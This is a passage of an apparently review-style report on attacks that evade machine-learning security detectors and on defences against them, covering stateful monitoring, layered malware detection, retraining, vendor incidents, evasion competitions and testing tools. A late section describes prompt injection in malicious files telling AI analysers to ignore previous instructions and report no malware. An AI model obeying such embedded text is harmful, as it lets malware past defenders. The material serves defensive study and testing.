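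Files and messages could be harder still, because near-duplicates are normal among them. Thousands of people may receive the same newsletter or install slightly different versions of the same program. A defender could count only near-duplicates of inputs that the model has flagged, but would then miss probes that the model lets through. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, prove upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of these defences can detect at a given false positive rate. Better fingerprints can improve this trade-off, but the defender still has to balance detecting more attacks against raising fewer false alarms, as with the model itself.

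### Attacks designed for stateful defences

Feng and colleagues tested four stateful defences against an adaptive attack that uses information from rejected queries. A rejection shows that a query was too similar to an earlier one, so the attack uses the first rejections to estimate how different its queries need to be. It then keeps them just far enough apart to get answers while still learning about the model. The researchers added this method to six existing attacks and kept the defences on throughout.

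None of the six original attacks succeeded against Blacklight. With the new method, at least one of them succeeded in 99% or more of trials on each of three image collections. The best attack on the smallest images needed an average of 1,540 queries. Feng and colleagues estimated the extra cost of getting past a stateful defence at from less than $1 to about $18 per image, based on the usual fees for online image classifiers.

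Feng and colleagues tested a stricter setting of Blacklight that treated less similar queries as matches. Blacklight's false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, yet every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. When they combined Blacklight with a second stateful defence, attacks succeeded between 63% and 95% of the time.

One of the four defences protects a malware classifier for industrial devices. Even before the researchers adapted their attacks, one of the standard attacks succeeded 91% of the time. After the changes, five of the six attacks succeeded in at least 97% of trials and the sixth in 30%. The classifier converts a program's bytes into a grid of numbers, and the attacks changed those numbers directly. A changed grid may not correspond to a program that runs, so the result shows that the defence can fail but not how often a criminal would end up with working malware.

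A smaller test used text, which is closer to mail filtering. In 100 trials, Blacklight reduced the success rate of a standard word-replacement attack on a film-review classifier from 100% to zero. A simple adaptive version of the attack succeeded 78% of the time, although it changed an average of 20% of the words.

These results seem to contradict those of Eykholt and colleagues because the two experiments treat an alarm differently. For Eykholt and colleagues, the first alarm ends the attack. In most of the tests by Feng and colleagues, an alarm only leaves one query unanswered, and the attack depends on being able to continue after a few alarms. A defence that quietly rejects queries may therefore let the attacker keep learning from the rejections, whereas one that alerts somebody who can end the attack is much harder to learn from. The earlier calculation on monitoring showed that even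 a modest chance of ending the attack can make a large difference.

### The cost of a flagged query

Similarity is only one possible warning sign. The model's own verdicts are another, because most users rarely submit anything that a security model flags. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that researchers should count these flagged queries separately, since each can lead to a suspended account or a blocked address. They define the cost of an attack as

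*Q*total × *c*₀ + *Q*flagged × *c*flagged,

where *Q*total is the number of all queries, *Q*flagged the number that the model flags, *c*₀ the small basic cost of any query, and *c*flagged the much larger additional cost of a flagged one.

Existing attacks do badly by this measure. On a standard image classifier, at least half of their queries were flagged. The attack that used the fewest queries made a median of 328, of which 244 were flagged. Another made 4,555, of which 3,843 were flagged.

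Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several attacks so that the model flags fewer of their queries, even if they make more queries in total. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 images that change gradually from harmless to forbidden, and wants to find where the model starts flagging them. Halving the range each time takes about ten queries, and the model will flag about half of them. Testing the images in order from the harmless end may take hundreds of queries, but the model flags only the last. The redesigned attacks use a less extreme form of this trade-off where they can, and they reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3.

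The most efficient attack cut its flagged queries by a little over half, which would leave about 105 instead of 244, but it made two to three times as many unflagged queries. If a defender had a 1% chance of noticing each flagged query, the attack's chance of staying hidden would rise from about 9% to about 35%. Another type of attack needed at least 350 times as many unflagged queries to cut its flagged queries by less than half. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that this trade is worthwhile only if a flagged query is roughly 1,000 times as bad for the attacker as an unflagged one.

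They also tried the most efficient attack on a commercial filter for unsuitable images, and the redesigned version got past it with 2.2 times fewer flagged queries than the original. Eykholt and colleagues reply that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. The redesigned attacks may also be easier for a stateful defence to detect, because they replace a few flagged queries with many similar unflagged ones. Monitoring both the similarity of queries and the model's verdicts should therefore work better than monitoring either alone, although neither experiment tested the combination.

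### When the attacker owns a copy

Monitoring works only if the defender can see the attacker's search, so it does nothing against the offline testing described earlier. A criminal who buys an antivirus product receives its signatures and often its model for examining files. The victim sees only the finished file, with no earlier alarms or similar queries.

An attacker without a copy of the target model can attack a substitute instead, and Eykholt and colleagues note that ordinary harmless queries may be enough to train one. Feng and colleagues exclude these transfer attacks from their study, as did most earlier work on stateful defences. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), an early proposal for a stateful defence, claims that such a defence might make a model robust to black-box attacks only when combined with a separate defence against transfer.

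Monitoring is more useful when the model stays on the defender's servers, and most useful when the model also gives outsiders no direct answer. A company that looks for unusual network traffic has no reason to tell the sender how suspicious a connection looked. The attacker may have to infer the result from indirect signs, such as a planted program that stops reporting back. That takes longer than reading a score, and by then the defender knows about the program.

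### Detection in layers

Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built a complete detector of this layered kind, because vendors do not publish enough about theirs to allow a proper test. It has three layers, arranged from fastest to slowest:

- **Signatures.** The system compares each file with 236 known malicious patterns and a list of known harmless files. A match settles the verdict in hundredths of a second.
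- **Static analysis.** A model made up of decision trees scores the remaining files using the EMBER features, without running them. This takes a fraction of a second.
- **Behavioural analysis.** An emulator, which imitates a Windows computer, runs the file and records what it does. A neural network then classifies the record. The emulation takes about eight seconds per file.

The main design question is which files should reach the slow third layer, the emulator. In the standard version, the static model can flag a file as malicious but cannot accept it as harmless, so every harmless file that is not on the list goes to the emulator. In the faster versions, the static model can do both. It estimates the probability *p* that a file is malicious, and the system accepts the file as harmless when *p* ≤ δ and flags it when *p* ≥ 1 − δ. Only files with scores in between go to the emulator. Ponte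 and colleagues tried twelve values of δ, from 0.0001 to about 0.037, in each of three faster versions trained on different amounts of data, which made 37 systems including the standard version.

The researchers trained the systems on about 100,000 files and tested them on 17,495 malicious and 19,809 harmless ones. The fastest system to train detected about 96% of the malware at a false positive rate of about 1%. Its behavioural model was trained on only 3,373 records, compared with 67,611 for the standard version. Clearing more files early also improved ordinary detection, because the behavioural model was less accurate than the static one.

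The standard version took at least four seconds per file on average, about ten times as long as the others. An organisation analysing 10 million harmless files a day from scratch at that speed would need roughly 460 such workstations running around the clock. Most real products would avoid some of this work by storing the results for files they have already checked, but the difference in cost would still be large.

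Ponte and colleagues then attacked the systems with altered versions of 700 malicious files, made by inserting material from harmless programs or adding bytes at the end of the file. The weakest attacker knew nothing about the system and tested the files on a public model. The others had extracted the signatures, the static model, or both.

The measures that let detection use fewer resources also removed much of the protection. The standard version was the most robust against almost every attacker, and the versions with the least training data were the least robust. The system that was fastest to train had a particularly serious weakness. With δ at its highest value, an attacker who lowered the static model's score far enough could get the file cleared before the emulator ran it. When attacked files did reach the behavioural layer, it stopped virtually none of them.

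Signatures were surprisingly effective. In the standard version, they stopped about 75% of the attacks by people who did not know them, partly because material copied from other programs can match a signature. When attackers knew the signatures and avoided them, they stopped only about 25%. The lower figure is safer for planning, since vendors often install signatures on customers' computers, where attackers can read them. Even that figure may be somewhat high, because Ponte and colleagues collected the signatures in 2025 and the malware in 2022, so some signature writers may already have known these files.

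Combining the layers did not multiply their protection, because the behavioural model was too weak to catch many of the altered files that got past the static one. The attacks also slowed the system, because the altered files were larger, took longer to examine and reached the emulator more often. If the emulator runs on the vendor's servers while the file is already on the victim's computer, the extra seconds may give the malware time to act.

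The defences are probably less robust than these figures suggest. None of the attacks tried to hide a program's behaviour, and none used the full system's responses to guide the search, because waiting for the emulator at every step would have taken too long. Ponte and colleagues also did not test compression or encryption separately. They left out files the emulator could not process, which a real product has to classify. Finally, a false positive rate of 1% is ten times the limit Joyce and colleagues give for many malware tasks.

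### What retraining repairs

Layered defences and monitoring can reveal a successful evasion, but the model will keep making the same mistake until somebody updates it. Retraining also deals with concept drift, as both harmless software and malware change over time. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) took detectors trained on apps from 2012 to 2015 and tested them on apps from the following four years. Detection rates varied considerably between periods, and false alarms increased over time.

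Updating a malware detector requires correctly labelled files, which take time to collect. *Mitigating the Impact of Malware Evolution on API Sequence-based Windows Malware Detector* (2024) notes that new malware can exploit the old model during any delay. Some systems reduce the delay by letting the detector label new files itself, though its mistakes can then enter the training data. Others hold back unfamiliar files until an expert has examined them. A third approach is to find features that change more slowly, for example by treating system functions with the same purpose as equivalent.

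Retraining can also make an attacker's earlier work less useful. *Learning detectors of malicious web requests for intrusion detection in network traffic* (2017) describes a detector whose training is partly random, so each update relies on somewhat different features. If an attacker finds a pattern of web addresses that the detector misses, the next version may catch it. However, an attacker who can query the new version can search again. McFadden and colleagues found that ordinary updates can also weaken a hardened model unless the defender repeats the hardening each time.

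### How an update can lose detections

A new model can be better on average and still miss malware that the old one caught. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) calls this security regression. It measures the problem by testing both models on the same *N* files and calculating

(number of files that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) / *N*.

Suppose an old model catches 900 of 1,000 malicious files and its replacement catches 930, raising the detection rate from 90% to 93%. The new model may have caught 50 files that the old one missed and missed 20 that the old one caught, in which case the regression rate is 2%. An organisation that looks only at the overall detection rate will not notice the loss, and a criminal who kept those 20 files can use them again.

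Signatures can prevent some of these losses, because a signature that matches a known file will still match it after the model changes. They help less if the attacker alters the file slightly. A defender can also keep the old model and add a second detector for what it misses. *Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) describes one by Kozák and colleagues that was trained only on files altered to evade detection and raised the detection rate from 91% to more than 97%. If the second detector can only add alarms, the defender keeps the old model's detections, but also gets false alarms from both. Rullo points out that Kozák and colleagues used the same attacks for training and testing, so the gain against a different attack could be much smaller.

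### Preparing for a new campaign

Retraining is hardest at the start of a malware campaign, when the defender has only a few examples. Rullo simulated this with 57 malware families collected in 2019 and 2020. For each family, he trained MalConv, the neural network mentioned in earlier experiments, on only five of that family's files and the malware from all the other families. He then tested it on the family's ten most recent files. MalConv caught 510 of the 570 test files. It caught every file from 34 families but missed nine of the ten from one family.

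Phantomware, Rullo's method, tries to prepare the detector for variants that do not exist yet. It works inside the neural network, which represents each file as a list of 128 numbers before giving a verdict. The method selects harmless files that lie close to the new family or at the outer edge of the harmless group. It then calculates a direction Δ that leads from these harmless files towards the five malicious ones, with more weight on the numbers that separate the two groups best. If *g* is the list for a harmless file, the artificial example is

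*m* = *g* + αΔ,

where α is a random number between 0.1 and 1. Small values give examples that look almost harmless, and larger ones give examples closer to the known malware. No actual program corresponds to these lists, so nobody has to check whether an altered file still works. Rullo added 50 such examples for each of the 23 difficult families, labelled them as malicious and retrained only the last layer of the network.

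The number of detected files rose from 510 to 558, or from 89% to 98%. Preparing the examples took about six minutes per family. Rullo also used eleven attacks to generate evasive files from the same malware, which took about 655 minutes per family. Training on those files gave similar detection rates for most families, but Phantomware did better on five. The number of artificial examples mattered less than their variety, since 500 worked about as well as 50.

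Most organisations could not accept the increase in false alarms. MalConv had wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of harmless files, while the retrained versions flagged between 1% and 8%. With 10 million harmless files a day, the retrained versions would raise between 100,000 and 800,000 false alarms daily. False alarms increase because the method teaches the network to treat areas close to harmless files as malicious. Rullo reports no comparison at an equal false positive rate, so lowering MalConv's original threshold might have achieved part of the gain.

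The retrained detectors also caught 1,886 of 1,961 files (96%) that had been altered to evade the original MalConv. This tests whether an old attack still works after the update. Rullo did not test an attacker who has a copy of the new version and searches for files that evade it.

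## Tests of products in use and recorded attacks

Researchers built or trained most of the detectors in these experiments themselves, because vendors publish little about their products. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only 20% of the papers included experiments on a real machine-learning system, and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Most evidence about products in use comes from a few tests by security researchers and vendors, and from scattered records of attacks by criminals.

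### The Cylance antivirus bypass

In July 2019 two researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber published a way to bypass CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs. They had a copy of the product and studied its engine and model, so this was close to a white-box attack. The model relied heavily on the text strings in a file and treated those from one video game as strong evidence that the file was harmless. An attacker could often change the verdict on a malicious program by adding such strings to the end of the file, without rewriting the program.

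Reported success rates differ. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes the researchers as saying the method worked on all ten of the top malicious programs of May 2019 and on nearly 90% of a larger set of 384. SecurityWeek reports over 83% for the same set. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from a US body that publicises software flaws, gives a rate of about 85% but says Cylance's own tests found 50%. The notice does not explain the gap, but says an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

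Skylight withheld some details but gave the vendor no chance to prepare a patch before publication. BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, replied within days that the bypass was not universal and affected only one anti-malware component, in certain circumstances. It said it would add tamper checks to the software that extracts features, make the model detect when a few features carried too much weight, and remove the features that were easiest to manipulate. Customers began to receive the patch automatically on 21 July, three days after publication.

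Removing features can increase false positives, as in the three-feature mail filter. BlackBerry did not say whether its changes had this effect, or how often a similar attack would succeed afterwards. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published strings from working and make similar attacks harder to find, but thought attackers could almost certainly still exploit the remaining features to evade the model. It based this partly on attacks against face recognition and self-driving cars, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files makes deception harder. Later experiments on malware detectors have largely supported its view that attackers could still succeed by adding material to files, at least against models without a constraint such as monotonicity.

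The published rates are based on how the product classified files. They do not measure how often the malware would have caused damage, because the product also had memory and script controls that might have stopped some of it.

### Scores that leaked from a mail filter

In the same year, researchers attacked Proofpoint's mail filter without needing a copy of the product. Proofpoint Email Protection wrote its spam scores into message headers, the technical lines that mail programs usually hide. If a customer's mail server returned a message because the recipient did not exist, the sender could get the scores back in the headers. The researchers collected scores and used them to train a copy of the model. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, the entry for this flaw in the public list of software vulnerabilities, warns that an attacker could learn from the copy how to write messages that score well. It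 gives no figure for how many altered messages would reach an inbox.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputes the importance of the finding. According to Proofpoint, the researchers had copied an interim score from one spam engine, and the product did not use that score directly to block mail. Most customers also ran a second engine that updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. Proofpoint changed its spam rules every five minutes, and separate parts of its products handled viruses and malware.

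These objections are reasonable because a copy of one component goes out of date and reveals little about the others. But Proofpoint published no test of the whole filter against messages written with the help of the copy, so the objections do not show how well the filter would have blocked them. Proofpoint also based its severity rating of 3.7 out of 10 on a small loss of confidential information and no loss of integrity, so the rating leaves out the possibility that a malicious message gets delivered because of the flaw.

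Proofpoint's advisory left the fix to customers. It recommended that they reject mail to non-existent recipients before it could bounce, and said that removing the score header was an option that would not make the product less effective. Both measures remove feedback that an attacker can use, but neither changes the model. Even without scores, an attacker can open an account behind the filter and see which messages arrive.

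### Kaspersky's attack on its own kind of model

The antivirus company Kaspersky described an attack it had carried out itself in *How to confuse antimalware neural networks* (2021). The network it attacked was trained on about 300 million files and was simpler than the model in Kaspersky's product, though Kaspersky described the two as similar. The detection threshold was set for a false positive rate of 0.001%, a hundredth of the 0.1% limit mentioned earlier. At that threshold the network caught about 60% of the malware in the test collection, so other parts of a product would have had to catch the rest even without an attack.

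Kaspersky's gradient-based attack, which used full knowledge of the network, made about 89% of the malicious files that the network had caught go undetected. If that rate held for the whole collection, the network's detection rate would have fallen from 60% to about 7%. Changing only the strings removed 80% of the detections, and changing only the statistics of added sections removed 73%.

Kaspersky also looked for a single addition that would work on most files, as the video-game strings had worked against Cylance. An averaged section removed only 17% of detections, and a set of them removed 25% to 30%. An attacker would have to tailor the changes to each file, which software can do, rather than copy one published addition.

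Keeping the network on the vendor's servers gave little protection. Kaspersky simulated an attacker who could extract the same features and scan files with the product but could not see the network. It trained substitute models on the product's verdicts, then altered files to fool them. These files fooled the original network about as often as those from the white-box attack, and sometimes more often, though finding the alterations took more steps.

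Several defences then failed. Training on another model's scores (distillation) did not help, and neither did adding random noise to the training data. A third method scored each file several times with parts of the network randomly switched off and looked for unstable scores. It flagged half of the altered files but also about 10% of the unaltered ones, far too many for a company that accepts one false alarm in 100,000. Kaspersky says monotonic networks would block its attack but does not report testing them.

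The attack changed feature values within limits meant to keep the file working. Kaspersky had found that one step required for a real file made almost no difference, so it skipped that step. The 89% is therefore best read as a feature-space result. The company says that fooling one model is not enough to get malware past its product, which also uses other models, rules, behavioural data and human analysts. That may well be true, but the experiment did not include those layers.

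### Gmail's malware scanner in 2025

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a test on a complete product, Gmail. Gmail uses a small neural network called Magika to identify the type of each attachment and send it to a suitable malware detector. Google had published Magika, so the researchers had full access to it, though not to the detectors behind it. They changed files so that Magika would misidentify them and Gmail would send them to the wrong detector. Changing 13 bytes was enough to fool Magika in 90% of cases, which let the researchers send malware through Gmail.

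The 90% figure applies to Magika. A misdirected file still has to get past the detector that receives it, so the share that reaches an inbox could be lower. The test still reveals a weakness that tests of a single malware model would miss, because the attacker never had to fool the detector designed for that file type.

The researchers also developed a defence, which Google deployed in Gmail. Against the hardened version, a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. This is a rare case in which researchers measured an attack on a product in use, repaired the component and published the attack's success rate against the repaired version. The 20% figure does not cover larger changes, though an attacker can often add thousands of bytes to a file.

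The paper also considers attackers who do not use gradients. It assumes that they would search in much the same way but pick changes at random and keep the best, as software testers do when they feed a program random inputs. This would presumably take more attempts, but it requires much less expertise.

### Competitions

Security companies have also invited the public to attack detectors. The best-known series of contests, the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, began in 2019 with malware detectors. Contestants received malicious Windows files and had to alter them so that machine-learning models classified them as harmless, while a sandbox (an isolated test computer) checked that each file still behaved as before.

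CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) describes a contest with about 60 registered participants and three models, two of them hidden from everyone but their developers. Five people got at least one working file past at least one model, and the winners got past all three. The winners had submitted one of the hidden models, which gave them an advantage few criminals would have.

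The contest also showed how easily a count of evasions can be wrong. For the last five days, a software fault made the checking system accept every altered file as valid, including files that crashed. The organisers first named a winner who had benefited from the fault, then revised the ranking.

The 2020 organiser separately uploaded ten of the original malicious files to VirusTotal, where an average of 79% of the antivirus products detected them. For the winners' altered versions, the average was 62%. Adding sections of meaningless data lowered it to 65%. Packing the files into ordinary self-extracting archives, the simplest change, lowered detection most, to 53%. Some products flagged an altered file after missing the original. These figures are only a rough guide to how commercial antivirus products would respond, because the test used just ten files and products on VirusTotal may behave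 differently from the versions customers install.

The 2021 competition drew more than 120 registrations. According to CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021), contestants made almost 90,000 malware submissions, and the best models missed fewer than 0.2% of them. Yet the winning attackers achieved 196 of the 300 evasions possible with 50 malicious files and six models, or about 65%.

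Both figures are accurate, but they measure different things. The 0.2% includes every failed attempt and covers only the best models, whereas the 65% reflects the end result of a search against all six. The 65% is more relevant to an organisation worried about a persistent attacker, provided the attacker can keep trying as freely as the contestants could.

To enter, a model had to flag fewer than 1% of the harmless files in a hidden test set. But Kaspersky, whose staff took part as attackers, reports in *How we took part in MLSEC and (almost) won* that the model that won the defenders' prize flagged most of the harmless files they gave it, which were ordinary Windows programs such as Notepad and Paint. A detector like that would be useless to most organisations, even if few attacks got past it. Kaspersky suspected that the hidden test set came from the same public collection as the contestants'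 training data, so models could pass the test without working on other files.

Kaspersky's team began with the gradient-based method from its earlier experiment. In local tests the altered files also evaded other kinds of model trained on the same data, but five of the six contest models still detected them. The team then did better by identifying the features that mattered and making cruder changes by hand. Some of its altered files failed the sandbox test, and the team came sixth. The gradient-based method's results in the contest support the earlier caution about the 89%, because success against a company's own model did not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

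The phishing half of the 2021 contest was much easier for attackers. Contestants had to alter ten fake pages so that they looked the same in a browser but scored below 0.1 on all seven models. CUJO AI had built the models for the contest, according to Microsoft (2021), the sponsor. Four teams succeeded with all ten pages, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

The models were not very good to begin with. Kaspersky, which won this half of the competition, found that four of the seven models gave scores well above 0.1 even to harmless pages such as Wikipedia's. Its team could see only the models' scores and relied mainly on experience of how criminals disguise phishing pages.

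Query counts also don't measure much of the work behind an attack. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained the teams' submission records and found that the two-person team with 320 queries finished on the last of the contest's 42 days, while the person who needed 608 queries finished after 12 days. The winners had deliberately waited to see how others did, so the comparison overstates their effort. But a criminal paid by results might well prefer the quicker attack with more queries if nobody is monitoring the number of queries.

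Later contests had other targets. Adversa AI's *MLSec 2022* (2022) reports on attacks against face recognition and phishing detection. In 2025 the European research network ELSA held a competition for Android malware detectors meant as a first line of defence. *DeepTrust* (2025), which describes the winning detector, argues that researchers usually test such detectors under steady, idealised conditions and pay too little attention to attackers' financial motives and to changes in apps over time. Both contests are useful for comparing methods, but a ranking of research detectors does not show how often commercial products fail.

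### What phishers did to a deployed detector

To find out what criminals do, Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held over 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then asked a cybersecurity company for records from its phishing-page detector, a commercial system that combines several image classifiers, including one that looks for company logos and another that looks for login forms. Attackers had no direct access to the detector's scores and could at best wait to see whether their page appeared on a blocklist.

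In July 2022, the detector examined hundreds of thousands of pages and passed 9,174 that it could not classify confidently to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through screenshots of about 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that might be deliberate evasions. Most of the others were hard to classify because they differed from anything in the detector's training data, for example by showing a new logo. The table shows the tricks in the 100 pages. The counts total 147 because some pages used more than one trick.

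| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in an altered style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Duplicated forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" wording, such as misspellings | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Phishers have used many of these tricks for decades to stop software from reading text in images. None of the tricks requires a gradient, a substitute model or any knowledge of machine learning. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that attackers have little reason to use heavy computation while simple guesses work.

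That conclusion is plausible, but the sample has two limitations. First, it contains only pages about which the detector was uncertain. The most successful evasions would have received a confident "harmless" score, so no analyst would have seen them. Second, the researchers chose the 100 pages by eye. An optimised attack can change an image in ways that people do not notice, so the researchers might have left out pages altered like that.

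Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that proving how someone made a particular page is extremely difficult, and that the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker. In slides for a 2023 talk, they answered "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

About 2% of the uncertain pages that the researchers examined looked like evasion attempts. If the remaining pages were similar, the analysts' queue for the month contained roughly 200 such pages. The researchers did not count the altered pages that the detector blocked outright or let through, so neither figure is an evasion rate.

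Research on network traffic suggests the same. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues' observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector. It argues that outsiders cannot see a detector's internals or easily query it, and that simple changes made without knowledge of the model are the more practical threat. The paper may understate the threat from gradient-based attacks, because it proposes doing without expensive defences against them.

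### Facebook's layered defence against spam

The same study describes how Facebook handles spam, with a co-author from its parent company, Meta. Suppose that a spammer wants to post an indecent picture with a link. In most experiments the spammer would face one classifier that reads the post and returns a verdict. At Facebook the post has to pass four layers:

1. The automation layer looks for scripts and bots. It also blocks the rapid, repeated queries on which many black-box attacks depend.
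2. The access layer checks whether the account obtained its permission to post legitimately, since most abuse comes from fake or stolen accounts.
3. The activity layer looks at behaviour, such as how fast an account acts and how it interacts with other users.
4. The application layer examines the content itself. This is where Facebook uses the kind of deep-learning classifier that researchers usually attack.

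The layers also share information. If the access layer rates an account as suspicious but not enough to block, the activity layer can allow it fewer actions. A separate component then selects the response, which might be to remove the post, ban the user, ask for proof that the user is human, or wait. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer was responsible, and may get different responses to the same post at different times.

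This design uses several of the defences discussed earlier. The fourth layer still matters because real users with genuine accounts also post forbidden content, and the first three layers are unlikely to stop them. But the study gives no detection rates or false positive rates for any layer, so the design is supported only by its logic and the company's experience.

Few organisations could copy all of it. Facebook controls the accounts, sees all their activity and can delay or withdraw a post. A company's mail filter receives messages from strangers and has much less information about each sender.

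### A fraud against face recognition

The most lucrative case in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, may be a tax fraud in China that started in 2018. A local government's tax system used face recognition to confirm users' identities. Two people got in by replacing the live picture from a phone's camera with video made from photographs of other people. They then issued false invoices through a shell company and, according to ATLAS, collected $77 million.

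People often and rightly cite this case as proof that criminals attack AI for profit, but it is weaker evidence about security models, because the system had to confirm a person's identity, not recognise malicious material. The criminals also replaced the camera's picture, so a more robust face-recognition model might have helped very little. Checking that the picture came from the camera would have addressed the problem more directly.

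*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from ATLAS, and lists reasons why many are weaker evidence of risk than they seem. In some, academics attacked a real product without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to attack it. In others, a successful attack would not have given a criminal what they wanted. The Cylance and Proofpoint cases were also demonstrations, but attackers have an obvious motive to get malware or spam past a filter.

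### Text aimed at AI analysers

Since security teams began using language models to examine suspicious code and messages, some attackers have inserted text in malicious files instructing the model to report them as harmless. This form of prompt injection counts as an evasion attack when the model's answer determines whether the file gets through.

In June 2025 the security company Check Point described an early example, a Windows program that somebody had uploaded to VirusTotal. The program contained text telling any AI that read it to ignore its previous instructions and answer that it had found no malware. The attempt failed on both OpenAI models that Check Point tested, o3 and GPT-4.1. The program looked unfinished, so it may have been an experiment.

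Two other reports from 2025 describe attacks found in circulation. The blog *Malwr Analysis* described a phishing message, disguised as a Gmail password warning, with hidden text apparently meant to occupy an AI tool with irrelevant reasoning. Koi Security found a malicious package in npm, a public library of JavaScript code, containing the claim that its code was legitimate and tested. Neither report showed that the text had misled a security tool. Analysts had identified an earlier version of the npm package as malicious in 2024, so it remained in the library more because removal was slow than because of the claim.

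These reports show attackers' intent more clearly than almost any other evidence. A sentence addressed to an AI analyser is very unlikely to be an accident, whereas a blurred logo might just be a poor copy. The reports are poor evidence of how often such attacks succeed, because analysts easily notice and write about a plain instruction but would be less likely to find a subtler one that worked. Check Point's test also covered only one passage and two models, which newer ones have since replaced.

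Inserting instructions that tell a language model to report malware as harmless may make the malware easier to detect if the model is only one of several checks. Harmless programs rarely contain such instructions, so a signature can match the text until the attacker rewords it.

### How often evasion happens

Nobody can calculate a general evasion rate from this record. The testers chose which products to attack, often because they expected to find a weakness, and had time to study them. Researchers also seldom publish failed attempts to evade a product. The success rates of 85% or 90% are therefore what a capable attacker achieved against a particular version. The Cylance and Gmail attacks both led to changes to the products.

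By contrast, incident collections undercount evasions because they miss the ones nobody notices. Even if a victim discovers the damage, investigators may learn that a malicious file got in but not why the detector missed it. Few people would record such a case as "adversarial machine learning". Even public demonstrations do not always enter the usual records. The Proofpoint flaw has a number in the list of software vulnerabilities, but the CERT notice on Cylance gives none.

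Vendors have the best data because they can compare what their detectors let through with what they later learned was malicious. They also have reason to be selective with it, because a published miss rate would help competitors and perhaps attackers. When a model turned out to be weak, BlackBerry, Proofpoint and Kaspersky each emphasised the rest of their product, but none published a test of the whole product under the same attack.

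Phishers routinely try to evade security models, since one vendor's queue for a single month contained at least 100 likely examples. Most of the tricks that researchers have identified are simple. In 2020 the consultancy Gartner forecast, as quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues, that 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples by 2022. The incidents recorded by then do not support that forecast. No gradient-based attacks have been confirmed, but this is only moderate evidence that they are rare, because investigators have no reliable way to recognise one.

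Cost is another reason to think these attacks are uncommon. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that criminals can optimise an adversarial example cheaply, but that building a tool to produce many varied attacks without a recognisable mark is expensive. He also asked why a vendor should prioritise this threat when so many attacks of more common kinds already got past detection. Engineering costs may fall as AI systems get better at writing software, so a low frequency in 2022 is weak evidence that the attacks are rare today.

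A vendor could measure the rate much more directly by taking a random sample of the files or messages that its detector accepted and examining them again some weeks later with newer signatures and behavioural tests. Analysts could then check the malicious ones for signs of deliberate alteration. The sample would have to be large because few accepted items are malicious. If one accepted file in 10,000 were malicious, a sample of a million would contain about 100, and analysts could tell from only some of those whether their authors had set out to fool the model.

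## The tools and guidance an organisation can obtain

Vendors publish little about what their detectors miss, so an organisation has to find out for itself how easily attackers could evade its detector. Free software can attack a model or help to harden it, public catalogues describe known attacks, and the US standards institute NIST has issued several documents on the subject since 2025. How much these resources help depends mainly on whether the organisation can retrain its detector or only use it.

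### Tools that test a model

IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library, runs published attacks against a model and measures how much its accuracy falls. Users have to write Python code and know the model well enough to connect it to the library. Gradient-based attacks also need access to the model's internals, whereas black-box attacks need only a way to submit inputs and read the outputs.

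Counterfit, which Microsoft released in 2021, automates evasion attacks from the command line. Someone has to write a short piece of code that sends inputs to the model and collects its outputs, but the model can run anywhere, including on a vendor's servers. The tool suits security staff who have never trained a model. NIST's Dioptra is a platform for running tests and recording their settings and results, so that a team can repeat a test after each update. It takes more effort to set up than Counterfit, which may be worthwhile for an organisation with many models but hardly for one with a single mail filter.

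The hard part of testing a malware detector with any of these tools is producing altered files that still run. Many attacks in general-purpose libraries come from research on images and change only feature values rather than the file itself, so the measured evasion rate could be too high. It could also be too low, because these attacks often allow only small changes. The team therefore also needs software that rewrites programs and a sandbox to check that the rewritten programs still work. Mail filters are easier to test because a person can see whether an altered message is still fraudulent.

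A team should also check that a tool is still maintained before trusting its results, because an attack that fails through a software fault looks just like one the model resisted. The team can check the date of the latest release, whether the tool runs with current machine-learning software, and whether the developers answer fault reports. Running the attack first on an unprotected model, which it should fool easily, will expose many of these software faults.

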